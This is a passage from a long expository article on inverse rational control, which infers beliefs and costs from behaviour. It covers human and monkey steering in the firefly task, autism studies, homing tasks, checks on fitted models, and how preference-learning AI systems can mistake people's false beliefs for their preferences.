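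A dislike of effort can't explain this, because it would make people stop short. More probably, they underestimate how far they have gone.

### Slow speeds or forgetful integration

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues compared two reasons for the underestimate. People might expect to move slowly, like the observers who see faint patterns drift too slowly. In the model, the logarithm of the prior is a straight line with slope *a*, and the variance of the sensory error is *b* times the measured speed *m*. Stocker and Simoncelli's formula for perceived speed, *m* + *a*σ², then becomes

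$$\hat v=(1+ab)\,m$$

If *ab* is −0.16, people feel they are moving at 84% of their real speed, so they overshoot every target by 19%. The overshoot in angle requires an *ab* of −0.44.

Alternatively, people might perceive their speed correctly but gradually lose track of the distance *d* they have covered, which researchers call *leaky integration*:

$$\frac{dd}{dt}=-\frac{d}{\tau}+v$$

Someone moving at 1 metre per second, with a τ of 10 seconds, has to travel 2.2 metres to feel they have gone 2, and 9.2 metres to feel they have gone 6. The percentage overshoot therefore grows with distance, whereas a slow-speed prior keeps it constant.

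In a 2018 comparison, the model with a slow-speed prior fitted better than the leaky model, by a factor of about 1.35 on a measure based on log-likelihoods. Noel and colleagues repeated the comparison with 39 adolescents and targets 1 to 6 metres away, and got a factor of about 1.2. These ratios are hard to interpret, but the remaining errors are clearer. The model with a slow-speed prior left no significant bias in distance or angle, while the leaky model, which also has four free parameters, left a significant bias in both.

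Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found that people overshoot nearer targets but undershoot those about 20 metres away or farther. A constant underestimate of speed can't produce this reversal by itself. The model agent can undershoot because it stops where it is most likely to be on the target, and its uncertainty about its position grows as it travels. If the uncertainty grows fast enough, the agent stops well before its average estimate of its position reaches the target.

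A different kind of leak could also produce the reversal. *Viewpoint oscillation improves the perception of distance travelled in static observers* uses an older model by Lappe and colleagues, in which people keep track of the distance *D* that remains, and this is what leaks:

$$\frac{dD}{dx}=-\alpha D-k$$

Here *x* is the distance travelled and *k* is the sensory gain, which is 1 for someone who perceives their movement correctly. Because the remaining distance leaks away, people think too soon that they have arrived. Someone who both underestimates their speed (*k* = 0.8) and forgets (α = 0.02 per metre) would stop after 5.9 metres for a target at 5 metres, 20.3 for one at 20, and 34.7 for one at 40. The comparison between a slow-speed prior and leaky integration doesn't cover this case, because each model has only one of these faults, and the leak in that comparison acts on the distance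 covered rather than the distance remaining.

The prior is also hard to distinguish from the noise. The average overshoot depends only on the product *ab*, so the estimate of *b* must come from the scatter of the responses. In the second half of the experiment, Noel and colleagues showed people after each trial where the target had been. Among the 25 adolescents without autism, the overshoot in distance disappeared and the overshoot in angle fell from 49% to 9%. In the fitted model, the improvement came from lower noise, with no change in the prior. For the angle, this would require the noise variance at a given speed to fall to about a quarter of its earlier value, although the moving ground looked the same. People may have paid more attention, since their responses did become less scattered. But they may also have learned to stop sooner, and the model has no parameter for that. The trials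 with feedback always came second, so practice may have contributed too.

### Changing the joystick and the ground

A belief that the joystick is slower than it is could also cause the overshoot, unless the optic flow corrects that belief. In *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task*, Alefantis, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022) tested how much people and monkeys rely on the flow by changing the joystick's gain, the speed that a given push produces.

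Three macaques did 500-trial blocks at each gain. For seven people, the gain changed at random from trial to trial. The table gives the slope of the response against the target, where 1 means no bias. The last column shows what would have happened at double gain if the subjects had steered exactly as before.

| | Normal gain | 1.5 times | Double | Double, with no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
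| Monkeys, distance | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 1.64 |
| Monkeys, angle | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.46 |
| People, distance | 1.33 | not tested | 1.27 | 2.66 |
| People, angle | 1.60 | not tested | 1.68 | 3.20 |

People adjusted almost completely when the joystick's gain was doubled, which is evidence against a mistaken belief about the joystick. If they had read the optic flow correctly, given it the same weight as their expectation, and overshot by 33% because they expected the joystick to move them less than it did, doubling the gain should have raised the overshoot to 60%, but it was 27%. The error therefore seems to lie in how people perceive or add up the flow.

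The results for angle are also evidence against a leak over time. At double gain, the average journey took 4.5 seconds instead of 5.9, which left less time to forget. A leak large enough to explain the 60% overshoot in angle at normal gain should have produced an overshoot of about 44% at double gain. The observed overshoot was 68%, which did not differ significantly from 60%. The results for distance are inconclusive, because a leak would produce an overshoot of about 25%, close to the observed 27%.

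The monkeys only partly adjusted to the higher gain. Assuming they never relearned the gain and estimated their speed as a weighted average of the flow and their old expectation, the distances they travelled imply a weight on the flow of about 0.5 at double gain and 0.65 at 1.5 times. They made most of the adjustment within the first 20 trials of a block and improved only slightly afterwards, so slow learning contributed little.

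Alefantis and colleagues also pushed the subjects off course for one second at a random moment in half of the trials. The subjects could not detect these pushes from their knowledge of the joystick. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the push and 1 means performing as well as without it, monkeys scored 0.61 and people 0.89. People tended to slow down when the push began, which may have helped them distinguish its effect from that of their own steering.

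Making the ground texture sparser raised the monkeys' average error from 0.65 to 0.80 metres. When the texture vanished, people's average error rose from 1.7 to 2.5 metres, and the scatter in their angles nearly tripled. Another 11 people saw the texture for between half a second and one and a half seconds, and the less they saw of it, the more they overshot. Alefantis and colleagues attribute this to the slow-speed prior, which has more influence when there is less to see. But once the texture has gone, a low estimate of the joystick's speed would also make people overshoot, so this experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

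One of their analyses is weaker than it looks. They predicted the logarithm of travel time from the logarithms of target distance and mean speed. A subject who integrates speed correctly should have weights of 1 and −1. Over all trials, the weights on speed were only about −0.3 to −0.5, but in rewarded trials they were close to −1. A rewarded trial is one where the distance travelled nearly equals the target distance, and travel time is always distance travelled divided by mean speed. The weights in those trials must therefore be close to 1 and −1, whatever strategy the subject used.

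People do not adjust to every change in the controls. In *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, the joystick sometimes controlled speed and sometimes acceleration, varying randomly between trials. People did not fully adapt, and a biased estimate of the control dynamics explained this well. A person can see a change of gain in the optic flow as soon as they move, but they need several seconds to infer a change in how speed builds up and dies away.

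### What the monkeys seemed to value

At the normal gain the monkeys stopped short, while people overshot. If monkeys share the human prior for slow speeds, something else outweighs it, possibly the reward. A monkey got juice if it stopped within 0.6 metres of the target, so a monkey in a hurry could stop at the near edge of that zone. Doing so every time would give a slope for distance of about 0.8, close to the observed 0.82. This can't be the whole explanation, because a monkey that was unsure of its position would need to aim closer to the target, but it shows why a model of steering needs rewards and costs as well as beliefs.

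Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, applied inverse rational control to monkeys in this task, using a family of trained agents like the one described in the previous section. The conference abstract, written with a co-author, reports that the fitted model captured the animals' behaviour. The fits indicated that the monkey changed the weight it gave to its sensations when the controls behaved unexpectedly, and that it valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side.

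The changing weight makes sense. If the joystick becomes unreliable, its past effects are a poor guide to the present speed, so a rational agent should rely more on optic flow. But the abstract doesn't give the size or direction of the change.

The preference for targets straight ahead is harder to interpret. A target to the side requires a turn, which takes effort and makes the monkey less certain of its heading. A heading error of 5 degrees puts it 35 centimetres off course after 4 metres, more than half the radius of the reward zone. The monkey might give up on side targets because they take more effort or are easier to miss, even though the juice is the same. Whether the fit can separate these reasons depends on which of them the model allows to vary, which the abstract does not specify. Making the joystick turn faster would be a useful test, because a preference that came from the effort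 of turning should shrink, while a real liking for targets straight ahead should not.

### Steering in autistic adolescents

Some theories of autism hold that autistic people rely less on prior expectations, and others that they combine information poorly over time. Noel and colleagues tested these ideas with 39 adolescents, 14 of them autistic. Before feedback, the autistic group overshot by 10% in distance and 52% in angle, almost the same as the other adolescents. The fitted speed priors did not differ significantly between the groups, and the leaky model fitted neither group better than the model with a slow-speed prior.

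The autistic group's stopping points were more scattered, their paths were less smooth, and the fitted noise in their perception of forward speed grew faster with speed. With feedback, the difference in scatter disappeared, but the autistic group's paths were still less smooth. Noel and colleagues point out that the extra variability could come from the senses, from movement, or from beliefs that change too readily.

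They also report that people with more autistic traits had more scattered responses, with correlations of −0.64 and −0.68 between symptom scores and a measure of consistency. The significance levels match a sample of all 39 people. The two groups averaged 33 and 14 on one of the questionnaires, so any difference in consistency between the groups would produce a correlation in the pooled data, even if severity made no difference within either group.

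Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024), in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, applied inverse rational control to 14 autistic and 25 neurotypical people in the same task. The two papers share authors and report the same group sizes, so they probably use the same recordings, although Chen, Noel and colleagues do not confirm it. If so, the fits are a second analysis of one experiment, not an independent replication.

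The model has ten parameters, five for forward movement and the same five for turning: the believed joystick gain, the noise in the joystick's effect, the noise in the optic flow, the initial uncertainty, and the cost of moving the joystick. The groups differed only slightly on any single parameter compared with the uncertainty of the estimates, so Chen and colleagues used a *support vector machine*, a program that looks for the combination of parameters that best separates two groups. The believed turning gain contributed most to the separation, followed by the noise in turning and the cost of turning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the autistic participants underestimated their turning speed and were less reluctant to move the joystick, which would explain why their paths curved more and why they accelerated faster at the start.

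The paper describes the separating axis as a visualisation and doesn't report a test on people left out of the program's training. This matters because a program that can combine ten parameters will find some separation between any two small groups. Even if the parameters of these 39 people had nothing to do with autism, the best combination would put the group averages about 1.2 standard deviations apart and nearly three quarters of the people on the correct side. The obvious test is to leave out one person at a time, train the program on the other 38, and check on which side it places the person left out. Repeating the whole procedure with the group labels shuffled would show how much separation arises by chance.

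A parameter can also rank high even if the groups do not differ on it. Suppose two parameters have a correlation of 0.9 within each group, and the groups differ only on the first. The combination that best separates the groups gives the second parameter −0.9 times the weight of the first, because subtracting it removes shared variation. A large weight on the believed turning gain therefore does not by itself show that autistic people believe the joystick turns them more slowly.

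### Whether the two analyses agree

Noel and colleagues found the same expectations and more noise in the autistic group, while Chen and colleagues found different beliefs and costs. The two models have different parameters, so these conclusions don't directly contradict each other. The simpler model has no joystick gain or effort cost, so fitting it could not have revealed a difference in either. The parameters listed for the inverse rational control model do not include a slow-speed prior, which best explained the overshoot in the earlier work.

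This omission could distort the estimates. If the model agent reads the flow without bias, it turns too far mainly when its believed gain is low. An agent that gave equal weight to the flow and the joystick would overshoot by 50% only if it believed that the joystick turned it at a third of the real speed. The people in Alefantis and colleagues' experiment seemed to give the joystick almost no weight, so no believed gain could have made them overshoot that much. The fitted gain may therefore partly reflect the effect of a slow-speed prior. The difference between the groups also needs explaining, because an agent with a lower turning gain should turn further, and the two groups overshot in angle by almost the same amount. Differences in the other parameters might cancel the effect, but the paper doesn't show this.

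Adding a slow-speed prior to the family of agents would let researchers choose between the two explanations by fitting. The recordings by Noel and colleagues are public, so other researchers could try this. Eye movements might also help, since Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues (2020) found that people's gaze follows the hidden target as they steer.

The evidence from these uses of inverse rational control on steering is therefore preliminary. It comes from a conference abstract and a short conference paper, and neither reports a parameter-recovery test at the fitted values or a comparison with a simpler model. The evidence for a slow-speed prior and the joystick experiments are much better documented, but that work did not use inverse rational control.

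### Finding the way home

Researchers have also modelled navigation errors as the result of good control under uncertainty. Kessler, Frankenstein and Rothkopf (2024), in *Human navigation strategies and their errors result from dynamic interactions*, studied the triangle-completion task, in which a person walks to three places in turn and then must return to the first, which is no longer marked. Distant landmarks may be visible, and in some trials the experimenters secretly rotate them so that the landmarks and the person's sense of their own movement indicate different home locations.

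The model agent has a belief about its own position and heading and about the positions of the landmarks and goals. Its sight, movements and memory are all noisy, and its memory gets worse with time. It chooses its path by weighing the distance to the goal, the effort of moving and how uncertain it would remain, so it may walk in a way that helps it find out where it is.

Kessler and colleagues chose the noise levels by hand from earlier research and used the same values to simulate five experiments from three laboratories. In three of them, the simulated stopping points did not differ significantly from the real ones. In the other two, which had several times as many trials, they did, although the scatter in people's heading was about right. With enough data, the first three might also have shown a difference, so the model is probably a good approximation but not exact.

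The simulations also offer an explanation for why people in one study relied on landmarks less than earlier researchers had calculated they should. The researchers had based this calculation on the scatter of people's stopping points when only one kind of cue was available. The simulated agents, which act well given their uncertainty, showed a similar mismatch, though the relationship was weak with three landmarks. The scatter reflects memory and movement as well as the reliability of the cue, so the calculation was the wrong standard, and the people may have been acting sensibly.

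Memory had the largest influence on the scatter. Removing perceptual noise made almost no difference in the experiment where people could see the whole layout at the start. The weights in the cost function hardly affected where the simulated people stopped, so stopping points alone would be a poor basis for estimating costs. Chrastil, Nicora and Huang (2019), in *Vision and proprioception make equal contributions to path integration in a novel homing task*, similarly object that triangle completion mixes sources of error that researchers cannot separate, since a person who misses home may have misjudged a side or a turn on the way out, or made a mistake on the way back. They propose a task in which people close a loop instead.

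The homing model assumes that the agent knows its own noise levels and how the world works, so it is not an example of inverse rational control. Estimating mistaken beliefs would mean running the simulation for many sets of parameters. A single trial takes 5 to 10 minutes, so one pass through the 272 trials of the smallest experiment would take one to two days. A network trained once for all parameter settings, like the one for the firefly task, would make such a fit more practical, but it would have to represent beliefs about every landmark and goal as well as the agent's own position.

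## Checking a fitted model against data it has not seen

The search for a best-matching agent always returns one, even when no agent in the family behaves much like the subject. A wide enough family would even contain a perfect match for any subject. For any recording, one can define a reward of 1 for making exactly the recorded movement at each moment and 0 for any other. A rational agent with this reward reproduces the recording exactly. The existence of a rational agent that fits a subject is therefore no evidence about the subject.

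That agent has as many free parameters as the recording has frames, and it predicts nothing about the next trial. The subjective actor that Straub and colleagues fitted to the blob recordings had eleven, six for levels of perceptual noise and five shared by all the blobs. Each person supplied 24,000 cursor positions per blob, so the model could easily have failed to match them. In the interview with Cashin-Garbutt, Pitkow similarly says that a neural network powerful enough to learn any function will pick up accidental patterns unless researchers build in some structure or have an enormous amount of data.

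A small family of models can also fail when the experimenter changes the task, because parameters that the change doesn't affect should keep their values. Suppose a person always corrects a third of the gap between the target's expected and sensed positions, however variable its steps are. If the steps have a variance of 1, an ideal observer with a perceptual variance of 6 does the same. If the step variance is 0.2 or 3, the ideal observer needs a perceptual variance of 1.2 or 18 to match the person. Bigger steps don't make the target harder to see, so the three estimates refute the ideal-observer model.

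This test does not rule out the subjective actor, since someone who believes the step variance is always 1 will also correct a third of the gap in all three conditions. To distinguish this person from the rule-follower, the researcher has to change the blob. If a clearer blob cuts the perceptual variance to 2, the person with the false belief should correct half the gap, while the rule-follower still corrects a third.

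The last column of the table covers the tracking fits and the two applications of inverse rational control to steering, one in monkeys and one in autistic and neurotypical people.

| Check | Failure it can reveal | Status in real subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate the fitted agent and compare it with the subject | A wrong assumption about how people respond | Tracking: good match in shape. Steering: no figures reported |
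| Fit some conditions and predict the rest | Parameters that change when they should not | Tracking: passed with a finger. Steering: not reported |
| Compare with rival explanations | A simpler or less rational agent that does as well | Tracking: only against simpler relatives. Steering: not reported |
| Test whether any rational agent fits | Behaviour that no fixed beliefs and costs explain | Not reported for either |
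| Look for an independent sign of belief | Beliefs that the subject does not hold | Steering: gaze follows the hidden target, but has not been compared with fitted beliefs |

### Simulating the fitted agent

In the tracking fits, the subjective actor's simulated cross-correlograms correlated better with the real ones than the Kalman filter's did. This is a limited test because a correlation ignores height. The two trackers in the earlier example, whose cross-correlograms differed only in height, would have a correlation of 1 with each other. The cross-correlogram also summarizes the same trajectories that were already used, frame by frame, to compute the likelihood.

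A check is more informative when it uses a statistic that the model cannot match by adjusting its parameters θ. In an LQG model the average response is proportional to the target's movement, so a step three times as large should produce a response three times as large. If people react disproportionately to the largest steps, no choice of θ will reproduce that. The fitted control cost is constant within a trial, so the cursor should lag equally in the first five seconds and the last five. A difference would suggest that people tire. Comparing leftward and rightward errors would test the assumption of a symmetrical cost. These comparisons need only the existing recordings.

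### Predicting a condition left out

The best check of this kind on real subjects is the finger-tracking test, in which the subjective actor usually predicted tracking at the omitted step size better than its rivals did. But the test compared four closely related models, and the best of them could still predict badly. Leaving out a middle step size also makes the test easy, because the model was fitted to both smaller and larger ones. Predicting the largest from the others is harder, and predicting a different contrast or a different task is harder still. When the subjective actor was used to predict thresholds in a different task, forced choice, its predictions were off by a factor of more than two.

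In a steering task, a researcher could fit the model to trials with the normal joystick gain, then use it to predict behaviour on the first few trials after the gain doubles. A model with the wrong combination of beliefs and costs might fit the first set of trials perfectly and still predict the wrong stopping places in the second.

### Rivals that plan less or follow rules

All the fitted agents plan ahead over the whole task, but a person might consider only the next step. In the earlier example, a tracker with a control cost of 2 closes half the estimated distance on each step. A person with a control cost of *c* who weighs the effort of each movement only against the distance left just after it will close 1/(1 + *c*) of the estimated distance, which is also half if *c* is 1. Fitting this person with a model that assumes full planning would therefore give a control cost of 2, twice the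 true value.

The planner and the short-sighted person behave differently if they know when the trial ends. With one movement left, the planner closes only a third of the distance, because the effort has no later benefit, while the short-sighted person still closes half. The tracking fits use a single steady-state gain throughout, so they can't show this change. A slow task with a visible countdown would be a better test for it.

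Pitkow mentions another rival account, in which the brain is a bag of tricks with no overall model. He replies that one can still ask why it has these tricks and how it chooses between them. That is a reasonable question, but the two accounts do make different predictions. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* reports that mice bias their decisions almost optimally towards what they expect, but they base these expectations on their own previous actions, not on previous stimuli. An observer who counted stimuli would behave much like the mouse after a correct choice, but after an error their biases should point in opposite directions. A researcher who compared only overall accuracy could therefore miss the difference.

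*Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* applies this approach to a belief about how often the world changes. In one of two conditions, people relied more on their prior beliefs, as if they thought reversals were rarer. The data did not support two other explanations, that people distrusted the evidence or that they filtered out evidence against their current view. Either would have made people less sensitive to the evidence, but they were equally sensitive to it in both conditions, and brain recordings carried the strength of contrary evidence equally precisely in both. Testing these alternatives makes a false belief about reversals a more convincing explanation.

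Subjects may also change strategy partway through. Alefantis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct policy identification via model-based belief update*, studied a monkey that moved between three food boxes with noisy colour cues. They computed what an animal with a correct model of the boxes would believe, then fitted several policies with random switches between them. In a simulated recording, the method separated monkey-like from random behaviour. For the real monkey they allowed three policies but left comparison with other numbers of policies for later, so there is no evidence yet that it used three. Because the method assumes the animal's model of the boxes is correct, a false belief would look like a strange policy.

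### Testing whether any rational agent fits

Economists can test whether choices are rational without first choosing a utility function, a numerical measure of how much a person wants each outcome. Suppose that apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a shopper spends 10 on 2 apples and 4 pears. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends 10 on 4 apples and 2 pears. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only 8. The shopper therefore preferred each basket to the other, which no fixed utility function can explain if the shopper always wants more fruit.

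By Afriat's theorem, some utility that increases with every good explains a set of purchases exactly when the purchases contain no such contradictory cycle of any length (Krishnamurthy, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*). A computer can check this by linear programming. If the purchases pass, the method returns a whole set of utilities, because choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. The test has to assume that people want more, because someone who is indifferent to everything could buy anything. It therefore answers the objection that anything can be rationalised only if the researcher first rules out some preferences.

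Krishnamurthy also treats agents who act on beliefs, and a version of the foraging task shows how such a test could work. A box holds food half the time. The animal gets a faint hint, and presses the button 60% of the time when the box is full and 40% of the time when it is empty. Food is therefore present 60% of the time when it presses and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If pressing cost less than 0.4 of the food's value, the animal should always have pressed, and if it cost more than 0.6, the animal should never have pressed. So if the animal chose optimally, the cost lies between 0.4 and 0.6 of the food's value.

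Suppose the experimenter then doubles the food and the animal's behaviour stays the same. In the first session, that behaviour implied a cost between 0.4 and 0.6 of the original reward. In the second, it implies a cost between 0.4 and 0.6 of the doubled reward, or 0.8 to 1.2 of the original. These ranges don't overlap, so if the cost is fixed, no rational animal that knows the box is full half the time would behave this way in both sessions.

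An animal that falsely believes the box is full only 7% of the time, and whose cost of pressing is 0.1 of the original reward, would act rationally in both sessions. But if the experimenter trebles the original food and the behaviour still doesn't change, no belief about how often the box is full can make that behaviour rational. Trebling the food lowers the odds of food at which pressing becomes worthwhile by a factor of at least 3, but the odds when the animal presses are only 2.25 times the odds when it doesn't. This assumes that the animal values three pieces of food three times as much as one, finds pressing equally costly in each session, and knows how reliable its hints are.

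This test answers the objection most directly, because it rules out a large class of rational agents at once, including many with false beliefs. It has to tolerate some violations, because a forager with a softmax policy sometimes takes the worse action and choice frequencies from a short session are uncertain. Kalman's condition on control laws is a similar test for continuous movement, although it requires knowing the dynamics the person assumes.

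### Gaze as a sign of belief

The checks so far use the subject's choices and movements, which the model was built to explain. Eye movements offer separate evidence. Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the Mind's Eye*, recorded the gaze of three monkeys and five people doing the firefly task. They used the subject's position at each moment to calculate where the eyes would point if the subject kept looking at the location of the vanished target. Their *target-tracking index* is the square root of the share of variance in eye position that this prediction explains, so 1 means perfect tracking.

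In the first half second after the target disappeared, the index was 0.73 for monkeys and 0.71 for people. In the last half second of steering, it fell to 0.35 and 0.18. These values are above chance, but at 0.18 the prediction explained only about 3% of the variance. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues expected a decline, since errors in a person's estimate of the target's position build up along the way.

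The eyes also followed the target better on trials where the subject stopped in the right place. At the end of steering, the index was 0.19 higher on rewarded trials in monkeys and 0.13 higher in people. Across trials, gaze error and stopping error had a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.04 when the researchers shuffled trials with similar target distances. The correlation is weak, but it would be hard to explain if gaze were unrelated to where the subject thought the target was.

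Moving ground can make the eyes follow it by reflex. To test for this, the researchers replayed the same scenes to the monkeys without the joystick. The index averaged 0.27 during steering and 0.08 during the replay, although one monkey showed little difference. Making the ground texture much sparser did not significantly change the index, which also counts against a reflex. But this result fits slightly poorly with the idea that gaze shows belief, since sparser texture made monkeys stop less accurately in the 2022 joystick experiment.

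In a further experiment, five people had to keep their eyes on a fixed cross in half of the trials. In those trials they were still nearly unbiased, but the correlation between target distance and stopping distance fell from 0.71 to 0.49. A score that compares success with chance across all sizes of reward zone, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.85 to 0.77. So eye movements help people steer, perhaps by making the optic flow easier to interpret or by helping them remember the target, as pointing a finger at it would.

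These results do not yet show that gaze follows a *mistaken* belief, because the researchers compared gaze with the target's true position. The monkeys were nearly unbiased, and so were the people in trials with feedback, the only human trials in which the researchers analysed gaze. The true and believed positions were therefore close on average. Before feedback, the same people overshot by 21% in distance and 78% in angle, so those trials would be a much better test.

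Suppose a person perceives 84% of their real speed and the target is 4 metres ahead. After 3 metres, they think they have covered 2.5 and have 1.5 to go, when they really have 1. If their eyes are 1 metre above the ground, they should look 34 degrees below the horizon, although the target is at 45 degrees. An agent fitted to the steering alone predicts the 34-degree angle without using any eye data. If the person's gaze matched this prediction, that would be strong evidence for the fitted belief.

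### Looking for the beliefs inside a network

Researchers can look for inferred beliefs directly in the activity of an artificial neural network. In *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, Wu and colleagues trained a network on what Pitkow calls a generalisation of a widely used foraging task, applied inverse rational control to its behaviour alone, and then searched its activity for the inferred beliefs. This is a better test than fitting simulated agents from the model's own family, because the network learned to forage through training and nobody built Bayes' rule into it.

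The researchers looked in the neural activity for the inferred beliefs, how each belief changes into the next, and how beliefs lead to actions. The paper's abstract reports that the method recovered the internal model, the reward function and the dynamics, but it gives no figure for accuracy. Pitkow explained in Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts* that if the modelled thoughts and their representations in the brain change in parallel, the model is probably capturing the right computation.

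The dynamics matter because a decoder can read out a belief accurately at each moment even if the network encodes a different one. The forager from the first section overestimates both how fast food appears and how fast it vanishes. Over the first eight steps after it empties a box, its mistaken belief and the correct one have a correlation of 0.99, so a decoder that can read one from the activity can read the other almost as well. But the gap between the belief and its final level shrinks by 30% per step for the mistaken belief and by 20% for the correct one. If the activity changes at the 20% rate, the network does not encode the mistaken belief that was inferred, however accurate the decoder.

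Decoders also need a baseline, such as a decoder applied to the network before training, because even random connections preserve some trace of recent events. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* trained recurrent networks, which carry activity over from one moment to the next, to estimate the value of a situation. It then decoded the task's hidden state from their activity in sessions not used to train the decoders. The decoders came close to the performance of the correct beliefs, which is the best possible, and easily beat decoders applied to the same networks before training.

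*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* used a similar method with networks that steer. It decoded each network's location from its activity and used the decoding error to measure how accurate the network's beliefs were. The errors were small at the joystick gain used in training, and the study then tested the networks at unfamiliar gains. For inverse rational control, it would be more useful to decode where the fitted agent thinks it is, which could differ a good deal from its true location at an unfamiliar gain.

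In a living brain, researchers record only some of the neurons and don't know how they represent beliefs. Pitkow calls an assumption about this representation a *linking hypothesis*. For example, neural activity might represent probabilities, their logarithms or random samples. If researchers can't find an inferred belief in the recordings, either the belief or the linking hypothesis may be wrong. The mouse study had to address a related possibility, that an apparent signal for expectation in a motor area was just preparation to move.

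*Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* reports the closest result from animals. It recorded prefrontal cortex activity while monkeys moved freely between food sources. A compressed version of the activity predicted the monkeys' next choices better than the true task variables did, and as well as the full recording. This is expected if monkeys act on their own estimates, which can differ from the truth. But the compressed signal came from neurons, not from a model fitted to behaviour. It is still untested whether a fitted agent's beliefs would predict the choices, or the activity, equally well.

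## What the method offers AI systems that learn preferences

Some AI systems try to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, which is much the same problem a researcher faces when fitting a tracking model. If such a system assumes that people understand how the world works, it will mistake their false beliefs for preferences and act on those supposed preferences.

### The wrong door

Suppose someone drives a powered wheelchair down a dark corridor to their bedroom, 5 metres away. Pushing the joystick moves the chair at 0.8 metres per second, but they think it moves at 1. They push for 5 seconds and stop after 4 metres, outside the study.

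The chair's software is meant to learn where its user likes to go. Its model uses the true speed and treats people's stopping points as varying around their goal with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres. The bedroom is four standard deviations away, so this stop is about 3,000 times as probable if the user wanted the study. Even if the software began with a 99% probability that the user wanted the bedroom, one trip would raise the probability of the study to 97%, and more trips would raise it further.

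Software that allows for false beliefs has two explanations, and both predict the recorded trip exactly:

| Goal | Believed speed | Push on the recorded trip | Push when asked to go 2 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom, 5 m away | 1 m/s | 5 s | 2 s |
| Study, 4 m away | 0.8 m/s | 5 s | 2.5 s |

The last column shows how to choose between them. If someone asks the user to drive to a mark 2 metres away, the goal is known and only the belief is uncertain. A mistaken user stops at 1.6 metres and a well-informed one at 2 metres. Four such tests would typically favour the right explanation by more than 100 to one.

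People who rate a machine's behaviour can mislead it in the same way. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood. A user who doesn't know this gives it low ratings for leaving the room dirty. The robot could then wrongly infer that the user dislikes sensible behaviour.

### Learning beliefs with rewards, or before them

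Machine-learning researchers recognised this problem before inverse rational control had its name. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, listed three unknowns: the agent's rewards, the true dynamics and the dynamics the agent believes in. With φ for the true dynamics, and θ split into rewards θ_R and believed dynamics θ_T, the log-probability of the recordings is, apart from a constant,

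$$\sum_t\left[\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t;\theta_R,\theta_T)+\ln T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t;\varphi)\right]$$

The agent's beliefs appear only in the first term, so all the evidence about its beliefs and rewards comes from the actions it chooses, and none from what happens after each action.

In their experiments, however, Herman and colleagues assumed that the agent knew the true dynamics. The agent crossed a grid based on a satellite image, where a move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. Their method estimated 45 parameters of the dynamics along with the rewards, and it needed fewer demonstrations than two earlier methods. It could use the agent's choices as evidence about ground the agent had rarely or never crossed, but only if the agent's beliefs about that ground were correct. If the agent avoided the forest because it believed the forest was harder to cross than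 it was, the method would make the same mistake.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) first estimates a person's beliefs from tasks with known goals, then uses those beliefs to infer rewards in new tasks. It models the person with a softmax policy like the one Wu and colleagues used for foraging. The method needs more than one known task, because if the person always heads for the same target, a belief that every key leads straight to it explains any key they press. With several targets, the same beliefs have to explain the key presses for all of them.

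One test used a simulated user with scrambled arrow keys in a 7 by 7 grid, where any of the 49 squares could be the target. The estimates of the user's beliefs became more accurate as the number of known targets grew. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn the user's rewards on its own but succeeded when given the estimated beliefs. A version of Herman and colleagues' method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first. In another simulation, the user thought the keys set the speed of a moving point when they really set its acceleration, and the estimated beliefs matched this.

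Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft between two flags. The method inferred that they played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistance program used this estimate to work out where the player meant the craft to go next, and chose the action that would take it there in the real game. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

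The improvement is real, but it is weak evidence about what the players believed. The assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which should help anyone with ordinary reactions, whatever they believe about gravity. The study did not test slowing the craft by the same amount without using the inferred beliefs. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people might know the true physics but plan with a simpler version because the true one is too hard to compute with. Only the experiments with simulated users tested whether the method could learn an unknown reward.

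Gong and Zhang estimated beliefs and rewards together from ratings. In their model, a person uses their own beliefs to imagine the best policy for the robot, then rates the robot by how probable its actions are under that policy. They simulated people who thought that the robot's up and down commands were reversed, or that all four directions were rotated. They report that a learner that ignored such beliefs could learn preferences opposite to the true ones.

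A 7 by 7 grid with a single goal shows how this can happen. Suppose a person wants the robot in the bottom left corner and thinks "up" sends it down. In the 35 squares of the middle five rows, they favour the same commands as someone who understands the robot and wants it in the top left corner. The commands they favour differ only in the 14 squares of the top and bottom rows, and a learner could easily dismiss those differences as noise. Gong and Zhang also tested people, using a coffee-delivery robot whose appearance gave a false idea of its abilities, and report that their method recovered the preferences that methods assuming correct beliefs got wrong.

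A later paper, *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), shows when fitting rewards and beliefs jointly should fail. The fit can explain an action either by raising its reward or by assuming the agent is more optimistic about where the action leads, and it cannot separate the two without a prior that restrains the beliefs. Others have tried to learn people's planning errors from data, as *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) did in grid worlds.

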